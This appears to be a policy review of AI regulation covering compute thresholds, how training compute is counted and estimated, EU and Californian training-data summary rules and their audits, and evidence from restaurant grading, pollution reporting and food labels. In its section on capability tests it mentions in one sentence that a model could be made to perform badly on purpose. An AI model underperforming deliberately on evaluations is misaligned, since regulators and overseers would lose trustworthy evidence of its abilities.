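Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have used them, are shortsighted and likely to fail. Governments never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Harms such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data already occur in models far below either threshold. If the rules don't define precisely how to count training compute, developers can arrange their training to stay under the threshold.

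Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Hooker headed the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, which based its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on the essay. Cohere has an interest in how governments regulate models, though that doesn't make the technical points wrong.

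Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accept much of this but still defend thresholds. They argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which officials should use as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do should then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

Compute is a practical measure for this job because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that supplies the chips can check it without seeing the model or its data. Developers also have a reason not to cut training compute to avoid the rules, since using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

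Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about than parameter counts or training compute, but they are much worse as a filter. They can't be run until a model exists, experts disagree about how to run them, small changes in wording can alter the results, and a developer could deliberately make a model do badly. Risk is even harder to estimate directly, because there is little historical data on the relevant disasters.

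The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. The main question is how much harm the filter's mistakes cause. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some extra tests and paperwork, and EU law lets it argue that the model poses no systemic risk. But a dangerous model may get no outside scrutiny if it falls below the threshold.

That second kind of mistake has become more likely since 2024. Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to have the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 5 to 20, and suggested that regulators might set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future gains. The tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to the new reasoning methods would use up that margin, and distillation and computation at the time of use add further gains.

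The filter is still useful for finding new frontier models whose abilities nobody yet knows. It is much less useful for tracking a dangerous ability once the methods behind it have spread. Ansari, reviewing the debate in September 2026, similarly concludes that training thresholds are worth keeping as an early screen but cannot govern what happens after training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers keep the option to replace the metric as well as the threshold value. The EU has some of that flexibility, since the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many people and businesses use it.

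### Regulating the company instead

A law could instead cover all the important models of any company that exceeds a certain size or spends more than a certain amount on developing AI. Such a rule would include a small model distilled from a large one, which a compute threshold might miss. It would also have handled GPT-5 better, because OpenAI's spending on compute rose even as its final training run shrank. Epoch AI's analysis of media reports indicates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which counting only the final run's compute would leave out.

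But officials can't tell from a company's budget which of its models to test. A spending rule would also miss a small firm that removes the safeguards from a powerful open model, and it could burden a large firm whose models are harmless. It would therefore work better as a complement to a model-based rule than as a replacement.

Compute thresholds work partly as spending thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and left out the cost of staff and experiments. The computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a fixed compute threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

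Regulators could also count users, as the EU does for online platforms, which face extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users. Counting users would identify the models whose failures would affect the most people. But it can't work as an early filter, because nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have.

### How many models cross the lines

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were below that level but couldn't rule them out. The first model it placed above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

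The number of models above compute thresholds should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its estimates for 2027 range from about 10 if investment is slow to about 80 if it is rapid. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and a median of 81 above 10^26 FLOP.

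All these projections date from spring 2025. Epoch AI's projections count models that share a pre-training run only once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as a single model. A regulator that treated each version separately would have considerably more models to supervise.

Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, thinks thresholds should change over time, but the direction isn't obvious. Algorithms are improving, so a given ability takes less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. The number of models is also growing, however, and higher thresholds would let officials give proper attention to each model covered. Raising thresholds in step with the largest training runs would keep the workload manageable, but it would exempt models as capable as those that prompted the rules.

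### What counts towards the total

A compute figure is of little use unless everyone counts the same things. According to a recital of the EU AI Act that Heim and Koessler quote, the total includes compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), fine-tuning and other work meant to make the model more capable before release.

The treatment of synthetic data can change the answer enormously. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, all of them written by the largest Llama 3.1 model. Writing text takes only two operations per parameter for each token, because the computer doesn't have to work backwards and adjust anything. The total then depends on what the developer includes:

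| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| The above, plus writing the data | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| The above, plus training the large model | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is about 800 times the lowest, and only the highest is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The recital's wording supports counting the compute used to generate the data, but doesn't make clear whether to count the compute used to train the model that generated it, a problem Epoch AI also raises. Including that training compute would account for where the small model's ability came from, but could also put thousands of modest models above the threshold.

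Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. When they wrote, fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, often at different companies, so recounting compute for each version would be burdensome. Excluding fine-tuning was reasonable in 2024, but the growth of reinforcement learning has made it harder to defend, because a developer could now put a large share of its training compute into a stage that the rules ignored.

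It is less clear whether failed runs count, because the recital's list doesn't mention them. If nothing from an abandoned run reaches the finished model, it seems sensible to leave that run out. Experiments raise a similar question on a much larger scale, because they can use more compute than the final run. Leaving experiments out keeps the figure tied to one model but understates the compute the developer used to build it.

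Hooker adds that companies often build on each other's models. A firm that continues training an open model may not know how much compute the original training took unless the first developer published the figure.

### Estimating a figure that nobody discloses

Outsiders can use the formula when a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens. Otherwise, they may be able to estimate compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need about 5,300 A100s running at full speed for ten weeks. In practice it would need more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

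Sometimes the only basis for estimating a model's training compute is a remark about its cost. Anthropic commented that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate its training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a roughly ninefold range.

When even cost is unknown, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed. Its estimate is the median across the tests. When Epoch AI applied the method to models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

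An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is over it. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores depend on computation at the time of use as well as on training. This excludes many of the models that regulators most want to know about. Compute estimated this way also can't serve as independent evidence of capability, because the estimate is derived from test scores.

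Compute estimates for whole companies may be more practical. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. These figures could help a regulator judge whether a reported training run is plausible, though they can't show which model the compute went into.

Regulators could also look for the physical signs of a large run, such as a huge data centre and its electricity consumption, but this assumes that the developer puts its chips in one place. Rahman (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated runs spread across many smaller sites in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that this could be feasible for a well-funded developer even above existing legal thresholds, though it would waste computing power and become far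 more expensive at the largest scales.

Nobody is known to have hidden a frontier run this way, and the result depends on extrapolating from smaller experiments. But the result means that the absence of a visible data centre is weak evidence that no large run is taking place. Rahman recommends that governments track chips, examine companies' accounts, encourage whistleblowers and require smaller computing clusters to be registered.

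## What do training-data summaries reveal?

A training-data summary tells the public roughly what kinds of material a developer used and where most of it came from. It rarely reveals whether a particular book, drawing or person's details were used to train the model, and it contains little information relevant to safety. The EU and California both require these summaries, but the EU demands more detail and can impose much larger fines.

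### The EU's form

Developers have to use a form that the Commission published in July 2025, even if they release their models openly. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides it into three parts:

1. General information covers the developer and model, the types of data, the amount of each type, the languages, and the date of the latest data.
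2. The list of data sources covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data.
3. The part on data processing covers what the developer did to respect copyright owners who had opted out, and to remove illegal content.

The developer reports the amount of data by choosing one of three ranges, which are even wider than the EU's ranges for parameter counts. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other.

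The required detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of that type; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from copyright owners | Whether there is any, and its type |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
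| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages), dates, a description of the content, and the most-scraped domains |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market; general information about any others |

The Commission requires developers to disclose little about licensed data because the copyright owners, as parties to the deal, already know about it. It also wanted to protect trade secrets, so developers don't have to reveal how much of each source they used relative to the others.

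The rule on domains is the most useful part for copyright owners. A developer must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took. Small companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer had scraped 20 million domains, it would have to list 2 million, while a start-up with identical data would list 1,000.

However, the wording leaves unclear whether each type of data needs its own list. It says only that developers must make the ranking "in a representative manner across all modalities", meaning types of data such as text and video. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), by the think tank Open Future, warns that in a combined list, sites with a lot of text could push out the specialised sources of a model's images. Open Future had drafted a stricter form with the Mozilla Foundation. The AI Office's earlier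 proposal was clearer. As the law firm Slaughter and May described it, the proposal required the top 10% for each type of data.

The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list. The AI Office will check whether developers have filled in the form properly, but will not investigate whether they used a specific work.

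### California's weaker law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI is challenging it in court. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics (Orr 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). These include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned the data, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. There is no standard form, so it is hard to compare companies' summaries.

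Shen and colleagues traced how the bill became much weaker as it moved through the legislature. It began in January 2024 as a consumer-protection measure, and an Assembly committee argued that Californians couldn't make informed choices about AI products without knowing what data went into them. Early amendments extended it to personal information and to changes developers make to their datasets. The California Labor Federation supported it because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers.

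Opponents argued that the bill's terms were vague and that it would expose trade secrets. Legislators then weakened it in several steps:

- Committee amendments changed the required disclosure from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary".
- The Senate version allowed general ranges for the number of data points and exempted more uses, such as systems for operating aircraft.
- Amendments on the Senate floor limited the law to generative AI and to the original developer of a system, even if another company later modified it.

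Enforcement is weak too. AB 2013 doesn't put any agency in charge, so the state's Attorney General will probably enforce it under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum of at least €15 million in the EU. Private parties can sue only if they lost money because a developer failed to disclose something. A copyright owner would not qualify just because she lost money when a developer trained on her work. Those who do qualify can obtain a court order or get their money back, but not penalties.

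A developer that discloses fully, however, may give copyright owners the evidence for a far more expensive lawsuit. Shen and colleagues point out that a company could rationally break the disclosure law and accept the smaller risk.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted statements about their training data by the time Shen and colleagues finished their paper in January. OpenAI's briefly describes broad categories such as publicly available data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, and acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic's was the most detailed. None was specific enough to protect copyright owners or people whose details were in the data.

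### What an illustrator could find out

Shen and colleagues distinguish documentation about training data (level 1) from access to the data itself (level 2), and subdivide both levels. The table applies their scheme to an illustrator who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on one of her drawings.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the illustrator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Sources, size, cleaning, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material | That the data includes copyrighted images |
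| 1b. Supply-chain information | How the developer obtained the data, with what licences and consent, and who labelled it | Whether the developer licensed images, perhaps from a site that hosts her work |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no to whether the data includes a given item | Whether the data includes her drawing |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or a sample | Probably nothing, unless the drawing happens to be in that part |
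| 2c. Full access | All the data | Whether the data includes her drawing, if she can search it |

The EU and Californian summaries provide only level 1 information. Suppose the illustrator posts the drawing on her own small website and on a large portfolio site. A complete EU summary might list the portfolio site among the most-scraped domains, but her own site would probably fall below the cut-off. Even if both sites were listed, she wouldn't know whether the crawler had reached her page or whether the developer had removed the drawing when cleaning the data.

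She has a better chance if the developer used a large public dataset of images. The EU form requires the dataset's name and a link, so she may be able to search it. But a match would not be conclusive, because the developer may have used only part of the dataset.

She needs a membership query, which neither the EU nor California requires developers to answer. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for this kind of mismatch between a law's purpose and the disclosures it requires. A query service could close the gap, but it would cost money to run and might reveal how a company builds its datasets.

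A service that let a copyright holder ask whether a model was trained on her work wouldn't solve all her problems. If the developer answered no, she couldn't check, because only someone with access to the data could confirm the answer. This is an example of the enforcement gap, the lack of any means to ensure that companies disclose what they should and do so accurately. If the developer answered yes, she would still need a legal claim, and knowing that her work was used wouldn't give her one where courts treat training on copyrighted work as fair use. Shen and colleagues call it an "impact gap" when accurate information fails to change what developers do.

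A copyright owner who can't show that a developer used her work may never get a ruling on whether the use was legal. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot in what the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* describes as the first generative AI copyright case to reach the EU's top court. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser concluded that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. That was one of his two reasons for finding the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. He discussed the law on training anyway, and the court makes the final decision.

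### Grading the summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the most thorough study of the EU summaries, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz divided the form into 242 items. They scored each item as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0) and gave more weight to the important ones. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores. They averaged the results into a transparency grade, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which covers whether readers can find and understand it.

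A January 2026 search of the web, model repositories, technical reports and companies' legal pages found four summaries, all from small or open developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft had replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

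An earlier search found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* repeated the complaint about OpenAI, Google and xAI. It argued that well-funded companies could complete the form if small teams could.

By 2 December there were 80 summaries on the audit's website, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, run from Trinity College Dublin. The auditors had graded 64 of them. They also listed 46 models that they thought needed a summary but for which they couldn't find one. The grades differ sharply between small open developers and the leading companies:

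| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

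The low grades reflect serious omissions. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), as of August no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the form requires it. Most said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody could look up the pages it contained. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, and website owners need the names to block them. The illustrator would therefore have had trouble with almost every route the form was supposed to give her.

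The grades have limits. The auditors treated optional fields as mandatory, so a developer could lose marks while meeting its legal duties. They could assess only the text of each summary, and a clear, complete summary could still be false. A summary can also get a high grade while disclosing very little. Bria AI, which says it trains its image models only on licensed data, got 95% for usefulness in the first round, partly because the form requires so little about licensed data. The auditors are also not neutral about the policy, since Gahntz works for Mozilla, which had campaigned for a stricter form.

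The list of missing summaries is also preliminary. It includes 14 Google models, but Google publishes summaries for broad families of models, and it isn't always clear which models each summary covers. It also includes four of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM ranked first in the Stanford-led transparency index in 2025. The list may also be too short, because it includes no Chinese models. In August the auditors had complained that Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi had published nothing for their recent models.

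### Did enforcement make the difference?

The duty to publish began a year before the Commission could punish anyone for ignoring it, which makes the dates informative.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duty begins for newly released models |
| January 2026 | The auditors find four summaries, none from a leading company |
| March 2026 | They still find none from OpenAI, Google or xAI |
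| 19 July 2026 | Google, Meta and OpenAI have published summaries by this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to impose fines |
| 7 August 2026 | The auditors have found 39 summaries, and think 20 models lack one |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 2 December 2026 | The auditors have found 80 summaries, and think 46 models lack one |

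The entry for July comes from Maynard, a blogger who compared the summaries and offers an innocent explanation for the pattern. Summaries for older models aren't due until 2027, so the companies that had published were mostly those with new models. This explains some of the gaps, but not the delay at the leading companies. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, after the duty to publish had begun, and the auditors could not find a summary for it in March 2026.

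Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested in December 2025 that developers were buying time until enforcement began. In March, an AI Office official said that the larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including through the summaries (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Several of them published summaries in the last months before the deadline, which is good evidence that the threat of fines mattered.

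In California, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted statements promptly despite the tiny penalties, at a time when the auditors could find no EU summary from any of them. The most likely reason is that the California statements were a few vague paragraphs that revealed almost nothing, while the EU form requires lists that could help rivals and copyright owners. Large fines may matter most when complying could harm a company's interests.

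In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It wrote to developers that hadn't published the form or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another, then fine it if it still doesn't reply.

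The number of summaries doubled in the following three months, and the number of models without one more than doubled. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, which had no summaries on the auditors' August list, now have them. It is unclear how much the requests contributed, because companies also released new models during that time and the auditors kept searching. Several of the newly found summaries are for Microsoft's older Phi models, which didn't need them until 2027.

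There is also little sign so far that enforcement has improved the content. The typical grades in August were C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the leading companies' grades in December were about the same. The threat of fines seems to have persuaded companies to publish something, but they probably will not publish the list of domains until the Commission decides that a vague summary breaks the law.

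### Checking a summary from outside

In a training-data summary, a developer may list data it didn't use or leave out data it did. Omissions are much harder to catch, because an outsider has to guess what is missing before testing for it. Shen and colleagues discuss several methods, all of which have serious weaknesses.

Membership inference relies on models usually assigning higher probability to text from their training data than to new text. The tester compares the probability the model assigns to each word of a passage with the results for similar passages that the developer can't have used. But training data is full of near-copies, quotations and translations, so a strong result for one article may arise because the model trained on another site that quoted it. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models completed passages word for word without having trained on them, by piecing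 them together from similar text. Conversely, a model can memorise a passage and never reproduce it when asked.

A canary is a unique marker that someone plants in data before a developer collects it. Suppose a website owner generates 1,000 random strings of characters, publishes one on her site and keeps the rest secret. After the model is released, she ranks the strings by the probability the model assigns to each. If the developer didn't train on her site, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so if it does rank first, that is strong evidence that the developer trained on her site. Artists can similarly hide a faint statistical pattern, or watermark, in their pictures and look for traces of it in a model's output.

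Canaries give clearer evidence than membership inference, but they can't reveal the use of anything a developer scraped before the owner planted them. Developers may also remove odd strings when they clean their data, whether or not they mean to hide anything. A single marker among trillions of tokens may also leave too faint a trace to detect.

A cryptographic commitment needs the developer's cooperation. Before training, the developer runs the dataset through a mathematical function that turns it into a short code, and publishes the code. Any change to the dataset would produce a different code, so the developer can't secretly swap in another dataset later. In principle, the developer could also prove that every step of training used only the committed data, without revealing that data, but researchers still have to make such methods much more efficient. These methods also depend on exact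 matches, so a resized copy of the illustrator's drawing would look like a different file. And a commitment can't show whether anyone consented to the use of the data or whether the developer paid for it.

The alternative is to let outsiders inspect the data. A US court has allowed copyright owners who sued OpenAI to inspect its training data, though searches for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations. In the EU, the AI Office has the power to demand documents and could use it to check a suspicious summary, but it won't search for individual works.

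### What data disclosure could do for safety

Lawmakers designed these summaries mainly for copyright owners, consumers and people worried about their personal data. The strongest argument for data disclosure as a safety measure rests on data filtering, which Bengio and colleagues describe and which can keep a model from learning about biological threats. Filtering is especially valuable for openly released models, because users who remove a model's refusals would still have to supply the missing knowledge through a prompt or further training.

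Current summaries would probably not show whether a developer had filtered its data in this way. The EU form covers the removal of content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. A published virology paper is legal, even if it would help someone build a weapon. The form has an optional box for other information about processing, but a developer could leave every dangerous paper in the data and still complete the form correctly. AB 2013 covers cleaning and filtering, but a high-level summary needn't explain what the filter was for.

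The AI Office is more likely to learn about filtering from the confidential documentation, which includes a general description of how the developer cleaned and filtered the data. To judge a filter, officials would need to know which subjects it covered, how it detected them, how much it removed, and whether the developer also applied it to synthetic data and later stages of training. Most of this information should stay confidential, because a detailed list of what the developer removed would show anyone planning an attack which material to look for.

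Adding a question about biology to the public form might achieve little by itself, because developers already answer the question about illegal content poorly. The auditors found that Microsoft wrote only that it "may" use certain filtering methods, and that xAI's section on illegal content for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

But officials can test the effect of a safety filter, unlike that of the illustrator's drawing. They can question the model on the subjects the developer says it removed from the training data. They would need a version without refusal training, since a model may refuse to discuss a subject it was trained on.

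The item on synthetic data may be the most useful one for safety on the current form, because officials who see a larger model named there would know that the developer had used distillation. However, developers have to name the larger model only if it is on the market. If it is unreleased, they can give a general description instead. The auditors also found that answers about synthetic data were often unclear.

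## When has compulsory disclosure changed behaviour in other industries?

Compulsory disclosure has often changed companies' behaviour, but has less often achieved what lawmakers wanted. Restaurant grades in Los Angeles affected where diners spent their money, yet the best evidence now suggests they didn't prevent food poisoning. American factories report releasing far less pollution than they used to, though some of the reported fall may not be real. Long notices that customers don't read change very little.

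### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card in the window with the grade from their latest health inspection. Inspectors had already been scoring restaurants for years. From January 1998, a score of 90 or more earned an A and a score in the 80s earned a B.

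Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003, found that:

- the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%;
- revenue had not varied with hygiene before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B;
- hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

To separate the effect of restaurant hygiene grade cards from other changes, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and admissions for food-related illnesses with those for other digestive illnesses. In 1998, food-related admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state. Admissions for other digestive illnesses in Los Angeles rose by 2.9%.

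The rise in scores was weaker evidence by itself. After the cards arrived, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors ignored a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. The claim that kitchens had become cleaner therefore depended heavily on the hospital figures.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

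### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and colleagues had also believed Jin and Leslie's finding, and were using it to plan a trial in Seattle. When they extended the hospital data from five years to 26, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before Jin and Leslie's data began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the cards were introduced. The outbreak had not reached northern California, which made the region a poor comparison.

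Jin and Leslie's model produced an apparent effect of about the same size when applied to the other southern Californian counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading.

A better estimate compares Los Angeles with the rest of southern California:

E = (F₁ − F₂) − (D₁ − D₂)

E is the effect of the grades. F is the change in food-related admissions after the cards arrived, D is the change in other digestive admissions, and the numbers stand for Los Angeles (1) and the rest of southern California (2). On a logarithmic scale, where 0.01 is roughly 1%, the figures are:

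E = (−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

Using the unrounded figures, Ho and colleagues report 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jin and Leslie had assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. With that assumption, the same comparison gives −0.28, an apparent fall of about a quarter.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They conceded that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

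*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives good reasons to doubt that grading had this effect. The benefit would have had to spread across ten counties covering 55,000 square miles and appear everywhere in the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of the 20,000 or more restaurants in Los Angeles. The outbreak is a much simpler explanation. Its main source seems to have been a single egg ranch, and the state responded with stricter safety rules for egg producers.

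The findings on scores and revenue still stand, since Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine them. The cards probably influenced diners and restaurant owners, but there is little reason to think they kept people out of hospital.

### A randomised trial in Seattle

The Seattle trial supports that conclusion. King County, which includes Seattle, introduced restaurant ratings in four areas in 2017, in an order researchers chose at random. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) describes a more careful system than the one in Los Angeles. King County's ratings used four inspections instead of one, counted only serious violations, and adjusted for inspectors who were unusually strict or lenient.

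The trial found no reliable effect on illness. Reported illnesses rose by 0.15 per 10,000 people (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.44), and even the most favourable end of that range would mean only 7% fewer illnesses. Independent inspectors, who observed kitchens without grading them, saw no significant improvement in how staff handled food. The county's own inspectors apparently became more lenient about serious violations, which counted towards the rating. They began to record fewer of these, but about as many minor violations, which didn't count.

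The county confirmed more outbreaks after receiving complaints, so the ratings may have encouraged diners to report food poisoning. But most of that increase came from one area.

The trial compared rated and unrated areas for less than a year, so it could have missed a slow improvement. Results from New York look more encouraging. Food Safety Magazine reports that after the city introduced letter grades in 2010, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year compared with the rest of the state. But this is the same kind of comparison that went wrong in Los Angeles, so the randomised trial deserves more weight.

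It is also unclear how much compulsion matters. Some cities in Los Angeles County initially did not require restaurants to display their grade cards, and scores there rose almost as much as where display was compulsory. Owners may have expected the rule to become compulsory, as it soon did in most places. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that when Maricopa County in Arizona made grades voluntary, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade.

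### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory to let Americans find out which toxic chemicals nearby facilities handle and release, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which runs it. Facilities report their own figures every year. In 2022, 21,752 of them reported releasing 3.3 billion pounds of chemicals, according to E&E News.

Releases of toxic chemicals into the air fell by 56% between 2005 and 2015, according to Door County Pulse's *Toxic Chemical Releases Fell 56 Percent*. EPA's *Toxic chemical releases have declined 21% in 10 years* (2024) reports a 21% fall in all releases between 2013 and 2022.

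Some of the reported reductions may not be real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always coincide with similar drops in the chemicals the monitors measured. A mismatch doesn't prove that a factory lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from other sources. But the agency's inspector general warned in 2019 that some of the published data were inaccurate (Price, 2019, *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert*).

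There is some evidence that self-reported lead emissions data became more accurate. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law, which describes how often each leading digit appears in many real-world figures. Genuine measurements often begin with a 1 and seldom with a 9, while people who invent numbers tend to spread the leading digits more evenly.

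Even a real fall may not be due to disclosure. The inventory covers the whole country, so there is no obvious comparison group, and other pollution rules and changes in industry also affect emissions. Manufacturers' releases fell by only 9% between 2013 and 2022, so they can account for less than half of the 21% fall. Much of the rest could have happened without an inventory, for instance because power companies closed coal plants.

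The pollution cuts that manufacturers promised before their first figures came out are better evidence than the headline totals, because the prospect of publication seems to have prompted them. Disclosure probably reduced pollution, but the totals can't show by how much.

### Food labels

Food labels are a popular model for AI disclosure, but the US government does little to check them. Shen and colleagues cite evidence from the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

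The 48% figure is old, and accuracy may have improved since. Without random samples it is hard to know.

US federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over a misleading label. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over a drink that Coca-Cola sold as pomegranate juice. Mexico seems to enforce its labelling rules more strictly, and its consumer agency has withdrawn thousands of products over faulty labels.

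Labelling rules can also change products in ways lawmakers didn't intend. When US law began requiring labels to declare sesame, which can cause severe allergic reactions, more products listed it. Shen and colleagues explain that a company is less likely to face a penalty for declaring sesame unnecessarily than for leaving it out. The rule therefore gave people with sesame allergies fewer foods to choose from.

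Trans fat is probably the best example of labels leading manufacturers to improve their recipes. US labels have had to list it since 2006, and many manufacturers removed it from their products. But local restaurant bans and publicity about heart disease also pushed them to do so.

### Notices that nobody reads

American home loans come with as many as 50 disclosure forms. Shen and colleagues report that these overwhelm borrowers and fail to curb predatory lending. Privacy notices have much the same problem. A customer comparing two apps would have to read two long legal documents, and would then usually have to accept an app's terms or do without it.

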